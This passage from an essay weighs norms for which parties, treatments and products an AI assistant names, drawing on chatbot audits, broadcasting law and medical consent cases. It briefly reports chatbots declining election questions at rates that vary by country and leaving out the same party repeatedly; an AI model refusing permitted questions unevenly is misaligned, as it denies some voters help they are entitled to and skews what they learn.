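The shopping and election studies offer little evidence that neutral mentions change choices, and a norm of balanced coverage may not be worth the trouble if it has hardly any effect. The first premise, that mentions change choices, is strongest for treatments and little-known products and weakest for large parties. In *Montgomery* the evidence was unusually direct. The health board's own expert agreed with the doctor that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and the court concluded that Montgomery would probably have chosen one.

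Wide reach may also be a poor basis for a legal duty. The FCC justifies the equal time rule by stations' use of the public airwaves, and the rule doesn't apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution, however large their audience. According to an FCC notice from May 2026, ABC doubts whether the statute would survive First Amendment review today, at least if applied to its talk show *The View*. A law specifying which parties American companies' chatbots must name would probably face the same objection. A company could still adopt a norm voluntarily.

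Damião and colleagues argue that search engines and language models fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which companies must assess and reduce systemic risks to democratic processes. This could require a company to measure how often its assistant names each party, without prescribing what share of mentions each should get.

The third premise is the most disputed, because popularity is some evidence of quality. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have more trust, better quality control and more satisfied customers. If an assistant knows little else about two programs, choosing the one with more users is reasonable. This justifies some advantage for popular products, but it should shrink as the assistant learns more about each one. Monaco and colleagues' criterion is that pages with the same content should rank equally, and the models failed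 it when they ranked a page lower under an invented name.

If a buyer worries that an unknown company won't honour its warranty, an assistant could look up how long the company has traded and tell them. Popularity is a much worse guide to political parties than to products. A party's vote share shows how many other people agree with it, but doesn't help a voter tell whether it shares their views.

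One objection to the fourth premise is that people who want more names can ask for them, and that long lists take more attention to read. In the earlier example based on Hauser and Wernerfelt's model, even a sixth brand wasn't worth considering. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court faced a similar complaint, that doctors don't have time to explain every risk. It answered that a legal duty makes even hurried doctors pause for the discussion, but it also said that bombarding the patient with technical detail doesn't fulfil the duty.

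Length is a good reason not to describe twenty programs in full, but a weak reason to leave out one sentence saying that six other programs would also suit the shop. That sentence also gives the owner a reason to ask for more.

### False balance

Equal coverage can mislead when the evidence is unequal. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Climate scientists broadly agreed that humans contribute to warming, but just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural variation alone explains it. The reporters followed a norm of balance and so gave readers a wrong impression of the science.

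Their study was about competing claims, whereas an assistant giving advice names options. Pine is standing in the election even if its plan for rents would fail. An assistant can therefore list all the parties without suggesting that their policies are equally well supported, as long as it discusses the merits of each plan separately.

This defence fails for many medical questions. If a patient asks what would help, naming a treatment implies that it might. Equal mention of an effective drug and a discredited procedure would then mislead as the newspaper articles did. The assistant could name the procedure and warn against it, but a patient who had never heard of it would gain little from the warning. It is better to leave the procedure out unless the patient asks about it or seems likely to come across it.

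### Invented brands and shell parties

A rule to name every option rewards anyone who can create more options. If one of the twenty software companies starts selling the same program under five names, the market appears to have 24 programs. When each is mentioned equally often, the company's share of mentions rises from 5 to 21 percent. A political group could likewise register several nearly identical parties.

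Legal rules of equal treatment avoid most of this problem by relying on a list that someone else has made. In the United States, equal time applies only to candidates who have publicly announced that they are running and are legally qualified for the office. In Germany, only parties that have submitted nominations receive election-related services. These checks exclude parties that exist only as a website, but not a determined group willing to meet the requirements several times over.

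Drug regulators publish lists of approved medicines, much as election officials publish lists of candidates. Accounting software has no official list, and a seller can publish pages about a new brand on sites that AI search systems are known to cite. Equal mention can therefore work for elections but not for most products. Fair exposure is less vulnerable to this tactic because a developer can count programs that differ only in name as one option. Proportional mention is hard to exploit with new names alone, since an invented brand starts with no sales, but it also protects established companies from real newcomers.

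### A party, a treatment and a product

The norms differ most clearly when applied to particular questions. In the table, a voter whose views match Birch and Pine asks which parties to consider, a patient asks what would help with binge eating, and the shop owner asks for an accounting program. Each answer about parties or programs can name about two, unless the norm requires more.

| Norm | Party | Treatment | Product |
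|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mention | All four parties | Every treatment on the list, including useless ones | All twenty programs, twelve of them unsuitable |
| Proportional mention | Oak in 80% of answers, Pine in 20% | Mostly the treatments in widest use | Mostly the best-sellers |
| Reasonable alternatives | Birch and Pine every time | Each treatment that doctors would consider reasonable | All eight suitable programs |
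| Fair exposure | Birch and Pine, taking turns to come first | A changing selection of the reasonable treatments | Two of the eight, with each in 25% of answers |

For the patient, the reasonable alternatives standard is clearly the best of the four. Fair exposure would mention treatments evenly across patients, but a patient who asks once might not hear of the approved drug. Proportional mention would repeat doctors' existing prescribing patterns, which is a problem if doctors also tend to overlook a treatment.

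Fair exposure suits the product question better. Eight programs are too many to describe well, leaving out one of several nearly equal programs does the owner little harm, and rotating the programs mentioned gives every suitable company some chance. But rotating a clearly superior program out of the answer would be a mistake, as the numbers above show.

The party question is the hardest. If the assistant judges correctly that Birch and Pine match the voter, naming Oak and Elm just as prominently would be unhelpful. But in the Dutch and German tests, chatbots misjudged which party suited a voter or repeatedly left out the same party. The less reliable an assistant's judgement of fit is, the stronger the case for naming every party and letting the voter narrow the list. Giving parties attention in proportion to their seats would also preserve the status quo, as Damião and colleagues point out.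 A voter who wants to know which parties fit is probably best served by a list of every party, followed by more detail on the likely matches.

### Refusing to answer

An assistant that declines every question about parties satisfies equal mention, because all the mention rates are zero. It also doesn't violate proportional mention or fair exposure, since zero is proportional to anything. It fails only under the norm of reasonable alternatives. Evenness alone is therefore a poor target, and a developer who adopts it also needs a minimum standard for how much help an answer gives.

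The equal-time statute in American broadcasting doesn't require a station to put any candidate on air, so a station can comply by excluding them all. According to a textbook page, Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, many stations avoided political programmes altogether, the opposite of what the rule was meant to achieve. The news exemptions of 1959 were partly a response to this.

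Refusal also has unequal effects, even though it treats every party the same. Voters are left with the parties they already think of, which are mostly the large ones, and don't learn about parties they have never heard of. Assistants may also refuse unevenly. In the 2024 audit by Damião and colleagues, the share of election questions that the two chatbots declined varied substantially by country. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason to report refusals by country and language.

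An assistant that declines to recommend a party can still name the parties. Listing those standing and linking to their programmes tells the voter what the options are without taking sides.

### What an assistant could do

A developer who wants an assistant to mention election candidates equally could connect it to the official list of candidates. The assistant would check its draft answer against the list and add a line with any missing names. To keep answers short, it could give the full list once in a conversation and link to it afterwards, an approach suggested by Ofcom's rule for repeated radio reports. The list only helps if the assistant uses it when giving advice, which ChatGPT 4.0 failed to do in the German test.

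Proportional mention would require a dated record of each party's support, like Ofcom's digest, for every country where people use the assistant. The developer would also have to publish how it weighs past votes against polls, because that choice determines whether a party like BSW appears. This is a lot of work for a norm that rarely helps the person asking. Proportional mention makes the most sense for questions about the state of a race, or for deciding how much space to give each party after the assistant has named them all.

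An assistant needs to know what a person needs before it can name the reasonable alternatives, so it could ask a question or two first. Some evidence suggests that this would help. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, describing the buyer somewhat reduced the advantage of popular brands, and Norwegian chatbots shifted to more specific parties when users described themselves. In the mental-health audit, models were far more likely to recommend lisdexamfetamine to patients when the question mentioned medications. Even when the user doesn't mention medications, an assistant could get part of that benefit by going through therapy, medication and other kinds of treatment in turn.

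Going through kinds of options can also produce unnecessary advice, such as the meditation app that models recommended for ordinary stress. The *McCulloch* example suggests avoiding this by including "no treatment" among the options whenever it is reasonable. Similarly, a shop owner whose spreadsheet works well might hear that they don't need a new program.

Giving suitable options fair exposure requires deliberately rotating which ones the assistant mentions. Random variation in a model's answers isn't enough, because it changes the less common names and leaves the regular ones in place. The developer could have the software gather the suitable options, shuffle those that are nearly equal and pass a few to the model. Shuffling the search results might also help with some assistants, since the model behind ChatGPT cited a source more often when it came first. Neither method helps an option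 that the search never found. Nobody can verify rotation from a single answer, so the developer would have to publish mention rates or let auditors repeat the same question many times.

Maier and colleagues' flight experiment is the most direct test of a simple remedy. Asking first for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. But a table comparing programs could still leave out the same six every time.

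Whatever norm a developer adopts, an answer could include a note about what it leaves out. For example, an assistant could tell the shop owner, "Six other programs also fit your budget and needs." It can write this truthfully only if it has searched a catalogue. A model that answers from memory can't count the programs it failed to recall, so the most it can honestly add is that the list is incomplete and where to find a fuller one.

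No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether such notes work. Readers may skip them, as people skip most standard warnings. A note that gives the number of other suitable options and a link would probably work better than a general caution. To test this, a researcher could give shop owners the same two recommendations with no note, with a general caution, or with the number and names of the other suitable programs. The researcher could then record how many owners look at a third program before choosing.
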